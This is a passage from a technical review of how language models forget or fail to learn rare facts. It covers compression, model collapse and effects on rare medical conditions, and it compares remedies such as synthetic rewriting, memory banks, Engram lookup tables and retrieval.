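Memorised passages are very sensitive to small changes in the weights, but each depends on different directions in weight space. The loss therefore looks almost flat along those directions when averaged over the data, while it stays curved along directions that many inputs share. For example, suppose a direction matters only to one passage, which makes up a millionth of the data, and the loss on that passage has a curvature of 100 along it. The average curvature along that direction is 0.0001, compared with 1 for a direction that has a curvature of 1 for every example.

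Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens. In three of its later layers, they kept the directions that accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature and removed the rest. The share of a set of memorised training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9 per cent to 3.4 per cent. The edit also weakened other abilities, to very different degrees.

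| Ability | Share of the original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The edited model could still find an answer in a text, but it had lost some of the facts it had stored. It also got worse at mathematics, which is more surprising. In one problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The researchers don't know whether the model had memorised sums or whether exact calculation needs its own narrow directions. Either way, removing directions that few inputs use damaged a general skill as well as recall of trivia.

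Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78 per cent for companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities. This is partly a result of the method, since an edit that removes what few examples use will tend to remove rare facts first. The ranking of relations also relied on figures for an earlier OLMo model, so the order is approximate. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among.

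### Pruning and quantising

Developers routinely discard information from trained models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantising stores weights with fewer bits. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning. Removing half the weights lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.7 to 75.9 per cent, and removing 90 per cent lowered it to 72.6.

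They then tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by significantly more or less than the average. It had for 170 of the 1,000 classes at 50 per cent pruning and for 637 at 90 per cent. Chance alone would produce about 50 at their significance level. Quantising to 8 bits affected 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method, and quantising to 16 bits affected 58, close to chance.

ImageNet's classes are of similar size, so these results mainly concern unusual images rather than rare classes. The images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed were already hard for the unpruned networks, which labelled only 40 per cent of them correctly. People who inspected a sample found wrong or inadequate labels on 20 per cent of these images, compared with 9 per cent of others, so some of what pruning removed may have been of little value. *As easy as PIE* (2025) reports a similar pattern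 in language classifiers, where light pruning barely changed average accuracy but sharply lowered it on examples where the models disagreed. Some of this difference is inevitable because the examples were chosen for that disagreement.

Moderate quantisation reduces language models' factual recall only slightly. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Models stored at 8 bits per weight did about as well as the originals, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements of capacity. Most 4-bit versions lost some accuracy, and the smaller of two related models lost more than the larger. Accuracy tended to fall most on relations that the original model recalled only partly. In a few cases, quantising improved recall.

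Pruning can do far more harm. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B answered only 1.3 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly after fixed-pattern pruning removed about 43 per cent of its weights. When an adaptive method removed a similar share, the model answered 25.2 per cent correctly. The fixed pattern also raised perplexity to about six times its original value, so it had badly damaged the model as a whole, not only its recall of facts.

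The clearest evidence on rare facts comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that stores part of its knowledge in large, separate tables. It looks up short runs of tokens in these tables and adds the resulting vectors to its computation. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) compressed or removed the tables without changing the rest of the model. They divided 5,000 PopQA questions into fifths by the popularity of the subject and measured the percentage of correct answers in each.

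| Popularity of the subject | Original tables | Tables at 1.5 bits per value | No tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 33.5 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| Second | 33.3 | 30.7 | 9.6 |
| Third | 37.9 | 35.8 | 10.8 |
| Fourth | 48.2 | 46.6 | 19.0 |
| Highest fifth | 68.3 | 68.6 | 52.0 |

Storing the tables at 1.5 bits lowered the model's score by 3.5 points on the least popular subjects but did not lower it on the most popular. Without the tables, the model lost 60 per cent of its correct answers on the least popular fifth of subjects and 24 per cent on the most popular fifth, but its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 96.4 to 95.8. Two other models with such tables showed smaller and less regular losses at 1.5 bits. One of them, LongCat-Flash-Lite, could hardly do mathematics without its tables, so such tables can hold more than facts.

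If compression harms rare content most, showing that content to the compression program might protect it. Most of these programs run a small sample of text through the model to decide which weights matter. *Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) builds this sample one text at a time, always choosing the text that adds the most new words. With Llama 3.1 8B, this sample gave better results than a random one in 24 of 33 comparisons. Under pruning, it raised the average score from 61.5 to 62.2, recovering about a fifth of the loss from the uncompressed model's 64.7. The gain was largest on a test of logical inference and small on tests of general knowledge. The study did not measure recall of rare facts, so it doesn't show that including rare words in the sample protects those facts.

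### Training on the output of other models

Rare content can also disappear between one model and the next, because language models now write some of the text that later models train on. Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 how repeated training on such text degrades models, an effect called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their account in two stages. In early collapse the model loses the tail of the distribution, and in late collapse its output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

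Sampling alone can remove rare content when language models train on other models' output. Suppose a word occurs k times in a corpus, and a model that has learned its frequency perfectly writes a new corpus of the same size. The probability that the new corpus lacks the word is about e^(−k), which is 37 per cent for a word that occurred once and 0.7 per cent for one that occurred five times. A missing word can't return unless someone adds outside text. After 12 rounds, with each model learning from the previous model's corpus, a word has a 14 per cent chance of surviving if it occurred once in the original corpus, 52 per cent if it occurred five times and 77 per cent if it occurred ten times. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to its count in the original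 corpus.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested the sampling explanation with simple models that predict each word from the previous two. The first model was trained on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later model was trained on text generated by its predecessor, with or without fresh passages from the book. Le counted words as rare if they were outside the 1,000 most frequent.

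| Training text for each generation | Rare words left in it after 12 generations (%) | Perplexity on human text, as a multiple of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | 20 | 7.7 |
| 10 per cent fresh text | 49 | 2.8 |
| 30 per cent fresh text | 75 | 1.6 |
| 50 per cent fresh text | 86 | 1.3 |
| All text from earlier generations | 100 | 1.3 |

For the mixtures of generated and fresh text, a calculation based only on sampling predicted the share of rare words to within three percentage points in every generation. Sampling was enough to explain why these words disappeared, so a decline in rare words across generations is not in itself evidence of weak gradients or a shortage of capacity.

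A little fresh text helps more than its size suggests. The fresh tenth contained only 15 per cent of the rare words, but the chain kept 49 per cent. In Le's theory, if fresh text supplies a share f of the rare items and copying passes on a share s of the others, the chain settles at

share kept = f / (1 − (1 − f)s)

With f = 0.15 and s = 0.82, this gives about half. Copying preserves most of what fresh text recently supplied, so it builds up over several generations.

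The main reply to the warnings about collapse is that developers can keep their old data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that several groups found that error stays bounded when generated text is added to the original data instead of replacing it. Le's last row is consistent with this, but its 100 per cent figure is automatic because it describes the training text, which always includes the original corpus. By the twelfth generation, the original corpus is about a thirteenth of the total, and perplexity is still 30 per cent above its starting value. Keeping a rare fact in the corpus prevents its disappearance, but its share of the gradient shrinks as generated text accumulates.

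Collapse was slower when Le used OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model from Meta. Each generation started from the pretrained weights and trained on the previous generation's output. After ten generations without fresh text, 59 per cent of the rare words remained, compared with the 33 per cent expected from sampling alone, probably because the pretrained weights kept reintroducing them. Filtering can speed up the loss. When Le's simpler models trained only on the generated samples that a reference model rated most probable, 2 per cent of the rare words survived, compared with 20 per cent when the filter kept half the samples at random.

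Old data can't supply facts that have changed since. Le also trained models on 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights retained more of the facts when they stayed fixed, but gave more outdated answers when they changed.

### What a model can gain by forgetting

Some memorised content makes a model worse. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which a tenth of the labels were random. The network memorised most of these labels and gave the wrong answer for 82 per cent of those images. After they removed its low-curvature directions, this fell to 3.5 per cent, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. A network trained only on correct labels reached 77.2 per cent, so the removal recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

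Forgetting might also leave more room for general skills. Badhe and colleagues cite work by Barron and White in which models with limited capacity put general rules ahead of individual facts, while larger models stored more facts and became worse at extending the rules to new cases. After Merullo and colleagues' edit, logical reasoning scores were up to 106 per cent of the original, which is compatible with this idea. But they only removed directions and did not use the freed capacity to teach the model anything else. They raise the possibility of smaller models that specialise in reasoning, which would test the idea more directly.

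The best-supported benefit of the edit is that the model recites less of its training text. Language models sometimes repeat private or copyrighted passages word for word, and the edit greatly reduced exact recitation, even for famous quotations that the researchers had not used to design it. They don't claim to have erased the passages, because further training can bring memorised text back. The edit also doesn't separate harmful memories from useful ones. Someone's home address and a village's founding date may each depend on directions that almost no other text uses, and the edit that reduced recitation also lowered the model's score on factual questions by 14 to 26 per cent.

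Methods that don't change the model's weights face the same trade-off. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits copying by keeping a large model's output close to that of a much smaller one. The paper tests this on short biographies, using Llama 3.1 70B and a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Loosening the limit quickly restored accuracy on well-known people, but accuracy on obscure people recovered more slowly and levelled off much lower. The small model had learned little about anyone, and the large model was unreliable on obscure people even on its own.

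### Why averages hide the loss, and who bears it

Rare content has very little weight in an overall score. Han and colleagues' summary score for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averages five groups of tasks equally. PopQA is one of seven tasks in the knowledge group, and the least popular subjects make up a fifth of PopQA. If the seven tasks also count equally, those questions make up 1/175 of the summary score, and a 3.5-point fall on them lowers it by 0.02 points. The summary score actually fell from 79.8 to 79.5, mostly for other reasons. A developer who saw only those two scores would have no reason to suspect that the model had lost about a tenth of its correct answers on the least popular subjects.

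Even a separate score for a rare category can miss losses within that category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and the generator's own output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share, and less typical images labelled as bags had taken their place.

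In medical imaging, such losses may harm patients with rare conditions. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned classifiers for chest X-rays and for photographs of skin lesions. The X-ray training set had 44,625 images with no disease and only 88 with pneumomediastinum, a leak of air into the centre of the chest. The researchers compared four pruning methods on two network designs, removing up to 95 per cent of the weights, and recorded how much pruning it took to lower the network's score for each condition by a fifth. With all four methods, rare conditions generally reached that point earlier than common ones and lost more at the highest level of pruning, although some conditions did not fit the trend.

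Two of the methods removed weights before the network trained on the medical images, and the other two removed them afterwards. Performance on rare conditions therefore fell both when a reduced network learned them and when a trained network was reduced. Khalid and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a network represents a common disease in many overlapping ways and a rare one in only a few, so fewer alternatives remain for the rare disease when weights are removed. Their overall score counts every condition equally, but only four of the 20 X-ray categories had fewer than 500 training images, so even a large loss on those four could lower the average only modestly.

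Language models have trouble with rare diseases even without pruning. Badhe and colleagues cite a study, MIMIC-RD, in which open models failed to identify about 60 per cent of patients' rare diseases even though the prompt described the relevant signs. The models probably lacked the link between the signs and the disease. Badhe and colleagues also cite tests in which models failed on reasoning problems written in African American Vernacular English that they could reliably solve in standard English. Such failures may have causes other than rarity, including how doctors record symptoms or how tokenisers split unfamiliar spellings.

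Feldman and Zhang warned in 2020 that any technique that limits memorisation, including compression and some forms of privacy protection, would lower accuracy most for under-represented groups. Choosing a smaller model to save money can have a similar effect, since some rare skills appear only in larger models. A hospital that tests a cheaper model mainly on common conditions may not notice that it gives worse answers about rare diseases.

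## What the remedies show about the cause

Each remedy for poor performance on rare facts also helps test what causes it, because different causes should respond to different remedies. More exposures should help if the training signal is too weak, and extra storage should help if the model lacks room. If the model has stored a fact but has trouble recalling it, training on a new wording should help more than training on another copy of the old one. Thinking before answering does help, which is also what we would expect if recall is the problem.

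### Repeating rare documents

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested repetition on computer science papers, US appeal court opinions and medical case reports that OLMo-2 models had not been trained on. They resumed training with these documents in every batch and filled the rest of each batch with ordinary web text. With a seven-billion-parameter model and a batch size of 64, scores on questions that required combining stated facts improved for about 20 exposures, then fell sharply as the model overfitted. When the researchers alternated the originals with nine paraphrases, scores improved for about 40 exposures.

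Overwriting can't explain this decline, because the documents appeared at every training step. Larger batches, which mix more ordinary text into each update, largely prevented the decline. At a batch size of 256, repeated originals did almost as well as paraphrases. Lee and colleagues think batch size explains why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrasing. Allen-Zhu and Li found that paraphrases raised recall of invented biographies from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent with batches of about 49,000 tokens, while Chang and colleagues found no reliable advantage with batches of about 4.2 million.

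Repetition can stop helping even sooner if the training text already overlaps heavily. *MeMo* (2026) trains a separate model to store the contents of a document collection as questions and answers, many derived from one another. Its accuracy mostly peaked after the second pass through this text.

Repetition may never be enough when a model has too many facts to memorise. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes models with 44 and 69 million parameters trained on company records. Up to a certain number of records, the models could memorise more than 95 per cent if they made enough passes through the data. Beyond that number, they could not do so even in 3,000 passes, which is the kind of limit the storage view predicts.

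Repetition also uses up the training budget. If pages about rare facts make up 10 per cent of a corpus, showing each of those pages 20 times raises their share to 69 per cent and cuts the share of everything else from 90 to 31 per cent. A developer can do this for a chosen set of rare facts, but not for all of them.

### Rewriting documents in many forms

A developer can have a language model write new texts about a document's contents instead of copying the document. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) did this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo listed the people, places and concepts in each document, then wrote texts about how pairs and groups of three were related. This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for each original token. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on these texts, then tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice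 questions without access to the documents. The training improved its score 80 per cent as much as having the documents available did.

Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each added token helped less. Going from 228 to 455 million tokens raised accuracy about as much as going from 10 to 20 million, but took 23 times as much new text. With plain rephrasing, accuracy levelled off much sooner. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports the same contrast on a larger scale. Paraphrases and generated questions stopped helping, while a more varied mixture of study texts, including some that linked facts or drew analogies, kept raising accuracy up to four billion words.

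Paraphrases stopped helping even though they restate the same documents, which suggests that the number of exposures isn't all that matters. Paraphrases may repeat a document's main points and leave out its minor facts. *AFCS* (2026) addresses this by extracting the facts first and then generating text for each one.

Lee and colleagues compared repetition, paraphrasing and retelling using the same number of tokens for each. For the retellings, a language model rewrote each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then trained OLMo-2 7B under nearly the same conditions as in its original training, with a batch size of 1,024. Before this training, the model correctly answered 34.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents. It scored 37.2 per cent after training on repeated originals, 37.5 after paraphrases and 42.3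 after retellings alone. Retellings therefore produced nearly three times the gain of repetition, although they contained the exact words of the answers less often.

The model learned the wording better from the repeated originals than from the retellings alone, as shown by the higher probability it assigned to the correct words for the missing ending of a statement. But it answered fewer questions correctly, which supports the recall view. The retellings probably didn't work by passing on a stronger model's knowledge, because those written by weak models were about as useful as those written by strong ones. The one-billion-parameter model gained little from the retellings, while larger models gained more.

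*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* compares training on repeated statements with training on varied examples. Models trained on repeated statements gave approximately correct answers 26 to 28 percentage points more often than exactly correct ones. On questions that required applying a fact, they gave fewer exact answers than models trained on varied examples.

An experiment in *User as Engram* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of cues. The method writes facts about a user into a lookup table whose entries respond to particular short runs of tokens. When the researchers stored a fact under one wording, the model correctly answered half of the reworded questions, mainly those that ended in the same tokens. When they stored it under all five test wordings, which took five times the resources, the model answered every question correctly. The test covered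 only four facts, but it shows how a model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to retrieve it for many questions.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) finds that models trained on very uniform contexts fail when the context changes, but that more varied contexts can slow learning.

### Removing duplicates and pruning facts

Developers can also strengthen the signal from rare facts by removing other text. If extra copies of common pages make up 30 per cent of a corpus, deleting them raises the share of every remaining fact by 43 per cent and shortens the gaps between its exposures by 30 per cent. If dilution is what makes rare facts hard to learn, this deduplication should help.

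Deduplication may help rare facts only slightly, because repetitive junk text did not impair the learning of useful facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. It can also hurt a rare fact. If ten websites carry the only page that gives a village's founding date, deleting nine copies leaves one exposure instead of ten. These are inferences from other experiments, which did not measure how deduplicating web text affects rare facts.

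Pruning removes some facts altogether. Ye and colleagues use the training loss to choose which facts to keep, and they also even out how often those facts appear. A 110-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text selected this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as one trained on the full text. Ye and colleagues report that this did not harm its general language ability.

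Either storage or exposure could explain the smaller model's success, because pruning the training text leaves more room for each remaining fact and also shows it more often. The strategies that Gu and colleagues tested have the same ambiguity. But the smaller model trained on pruned text also matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text. Ordinary training had therefore taught the larger model only about 1.3 times as many facts as it taught the smaller one, even though the larger model had about twelve times the room. The larger model should have had room for many more facts, so too few exposures or interference probably held it back.

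### Memory blocks fetched by topic

The most direct test of the storage view is to give a model more storage without enlarging the network that processes every text. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) did this at Apple in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. They kept most of the weights in a separate bank and fetched a small part of it for each text.

They first used an existing program to turn 3.2 billion web documents into vectors, with similar vectors for documents on similar topics. They sorted the documents into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and continued to a fourth level with 65,536 groups. A group can have its own block of weights, and blocks for broad topics are larger than blocks for narrow ones. For a new question, the system finds the closest group at each level, which takes 64 comparisons, and fetches the matching blocks. These blocks add units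 to the feed-forward layers of the main network.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained the main network alone on 1.1 trillion tokens, then attached the blocks and trained both on another 1.1 trillion. Each document updated only the main network and the blocks for its own topic. A third-level block therefore trained on about one document in 4,096, and these documents had related content.

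The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters in its main network and 21.1 billion in the bank, and it fetched 153 million of the bank's parameters at a time. The researchers asked for the atomic numbers of chemical elements and grouped the elements by how often they appeared in the training text. For the rarest fifth of elements, accuracy rose from 17 per cent without the bank to 83 per cent with it.

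The researchers also trained one general-purpose block, the same size as the fetched ones, to check whether this kind of improvement came merely from longer training and more active weights. On seven tests of specific knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter network averaged 49.7 per cent alone, 51.3 per cent with the general block and 54.9 per cent with blocks chosen by topic, so choosing by topic accounted for most of the gain.

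The bank gives the model much more room, but it also protects rare facts from updates on unrelated topics, and the researchers credit both effects. Extra room alone is unlikely to explain the result on chemical elements, because the atomic numbers of the 24 rarest take only about 165 bits to record, and a network of this size can hold nearly three billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. A capacity limit could still explain the result if more frequent material had filled that space.

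Another result from Pouransari and colleagues weakens that reply. Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model smaller than Apple's network, scored 96.6 per cent on the same task without memory blocks, missing only four of the 118 elements. Even if all four were among the 24 rarest, it still got 83 per cent of that group right. Its training was different from that of Apple's network, and was evidently enough for it to learn these facts despite its smaller size. Adding memory blocks did not change Llama's score, but it raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 270M from 1.7 to 49.2 per cent.

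### Lookup tables inside the model

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory design developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position in a text, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to convert each sequence into row numbers in large tables of vectors learned in training. The model weights the vectors in those rows by how well they fit its current representation of the text, then adds the result to its computation. Larger tables take more memory but hardly any more calculation.

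The researchers compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters that trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The other had fewer experts and 5.7 billion parameters of lookup tables. A third model kept the second model's experts but had 18.5 billion parameters of tables, which brought its total to 39.5 billion.

| Test (% correct) | No tables, 26.7 billion | Tables, 26.7 billion | Larger tables, 39.5 billion |
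|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

With total size held constant, the tables hardly changed accuracy on PopQA, the test with the most obscure subjects, even though they were trained with five times the usual learning rate and no weight decay, which should both have strengthened the signal from rare text. Giving the model 12.8 billion more parameters raised accuracy by a further 1.8 points. This favours the storage view, though the gain is small for so many parameters. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger tables needed more training, because their advantage in training loss was still growing when training ended.

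Engram may also suit some facts better than others. Its rows respond to two or three neighbouring tokens, so they can help a model recognise a name, but the name and the relation in a question are often too far apart for one row to cover both. The larger gain in reasoning suggests that the tables did routine work that the rest of the network would otherwise have done.

DeepSeek has since put the design into a released model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion parameters of Engram tables, which respond to runs of up to four tokens. Han and colleagues removed these tables and showed that the trained model relies on them for facts about obscure subjects. Their test does not show how many of those facts the model would lack if it had been trained without the tables. The comparison at equal size suggests that training without them could make little difference.

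### Finding documents about rare entities

Every view predicts that retrieval will help, and Kandpal and colleagues found that it helps most with rare facts, but the system has to find the right document. Many systems now use dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns questions and passages into vectors and the system selects the passages closest to the question. These networks also do worse on rare entities. In the PopQA tests reported in *RPDR*, the dense retriever NV-Embed put a passage containing the answer in its top ten for 90 per cent of questions about frequent entities but only 55 per cent of those about rare ones. The keyword method BM25, which doesn't learn from training text, did better on rare entities (63 per cent) than on frequent ones (54 per cent).

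The researchers then trained Contriever, a small dense retriever, on 22,000 generated questions about rare entities. They selected questions whose text another model could reconstruct from the retriever's vectors, assuming these would be easier to learn. Success rose from 52 to 75 per cent on rare entities, but only from 80 to 81 per cent on frequent ones. The network stayed the same size, so at least in this retriever, more training signal was enough to remove most of the gap. The retrained version could distinguish Pope John XIX from John X of Antioch, which the original had confused, but it still did poorly on names with unusual spellings. Choosing between the retrained retriever and BM25 for each question raised success on rare entities to 79 per cent.

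A model can still answer incorrectly when the retrieved text contains the answer. With the retrained retriever, GPT-3.5's accuracy on rare entities rose from 23 to 41 per cent, although the retrieved text contained the answer to 75 per cent of the questions. Newer models probably make better use of retrieved text, but they still can't use passages that the retriever misses.

Such misses can be systematic. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) sampled entities from Wikidata and tested whether a retriever could find each one from the descriptions of related entities. The original Contriever ranked the target among the top 50 of 800 candidates about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for random ranking. This test is harder than ordinary question answering because the description used as a query need not mention the target. The same entities tended to fail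 repeatedly, and the researchers could partly predict which ones from their vectors alone. Adding background text from Wikipedia to documents about entities at risk of being missed improved retrieval scores on three benchmarks by an average of 3.4 to 4.5 points.

Sometimes there is no document to retrieve. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images using Wikipedia and Wikidata. It scored 70.1 per cent on popular entities and 44.9 per cent on rare ones, partly because those sources contain little about the rare ones. After the researchers added about 140 million passages, accuracy on rare entities rose to 52.7 per cent, still 19 points below accuracy on popular ones.

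Retrieval can also help with text the model has already seen. In *LongTail-Swap*, most of the small models did better on the rarest words when the researchers put a training sentence containing the word before the test sentence. Two of the models gained between 7 and 13 points. The models had learned too little from that sentence in training, or could not recall what they had learned. On more common words, the extra sentence usually lowered scores.

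### Comparing the remedies

| What changes | View that predicts success | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies of a document | Training signal | Improvement for about 20 exposures, then decline, with small batches | Less training on other text |
| Many new texts about a document | Training signal and recall | 80% of the gain from having the documents available | 350 generated tokens per original token |
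| Retellings in place of copies, with equal text | Recall | Accuracy of 42.3% instead of 37.2% | Generating the retellings |
| Fewer facts, more evenly repeated | Training signal and storage | 1.3 times as many facts memorised | Loss of the facts left out |
| Memory blocks fetched by topic | Storage and training signal | 17% to 83% on the rarest elements | A bank of 21.1 billion parameters and a second long training run |
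| Lookup tables, same total size | Training signal, if the tables reduce interference | 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA | Fewer experts |
| Larger lookup tables | Storage | 19.4% to 21.2% on PopQA | 12.8 billion more parameters |
| Retrieved documents | All | 23% to 41% on rare entities with GPT-3.5 | A search index and longer prompts |

The effects come from different tests and models, so their sizes can't be compared across rows. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that held one possible cause fixed. Retellings worked better than copies when the amount of text and the model were the same, so neither extra storage nor extra training explains the difference. This favours the recall view, although retellings may also help a model store a fact by connecting it to what it has already learned.

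Synthetic rewriting is harder to interpret because every view predicts some benefit from it. A hundred new texts about a village give the model more exposures to its founding date and more wordings that might match a question, and they often state the fact in both directions. They also increase the fact's share of the corpus, which makes even a model with limited room more likely to store it. The gains from paraphrases level off early, which suggests that exposures alone don't explain the whole benefit.

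The evidence from memory blocks is similarly ambiguous because Apple's design both increased total storage and reduced interference. Training an ordinary model on the same text, with as many parameters as the main network and bank combined, could separate these effects. If it learned the rare elements equally well, the extra storage would be enough to explain the improvement. If it did worse, protection from unrelated updates would matter too. Cheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison for lookup tables and found almost no difference on PopQA, but their tables divide text by short runs of tokens, so the result may not hold for blocks divided by topic.
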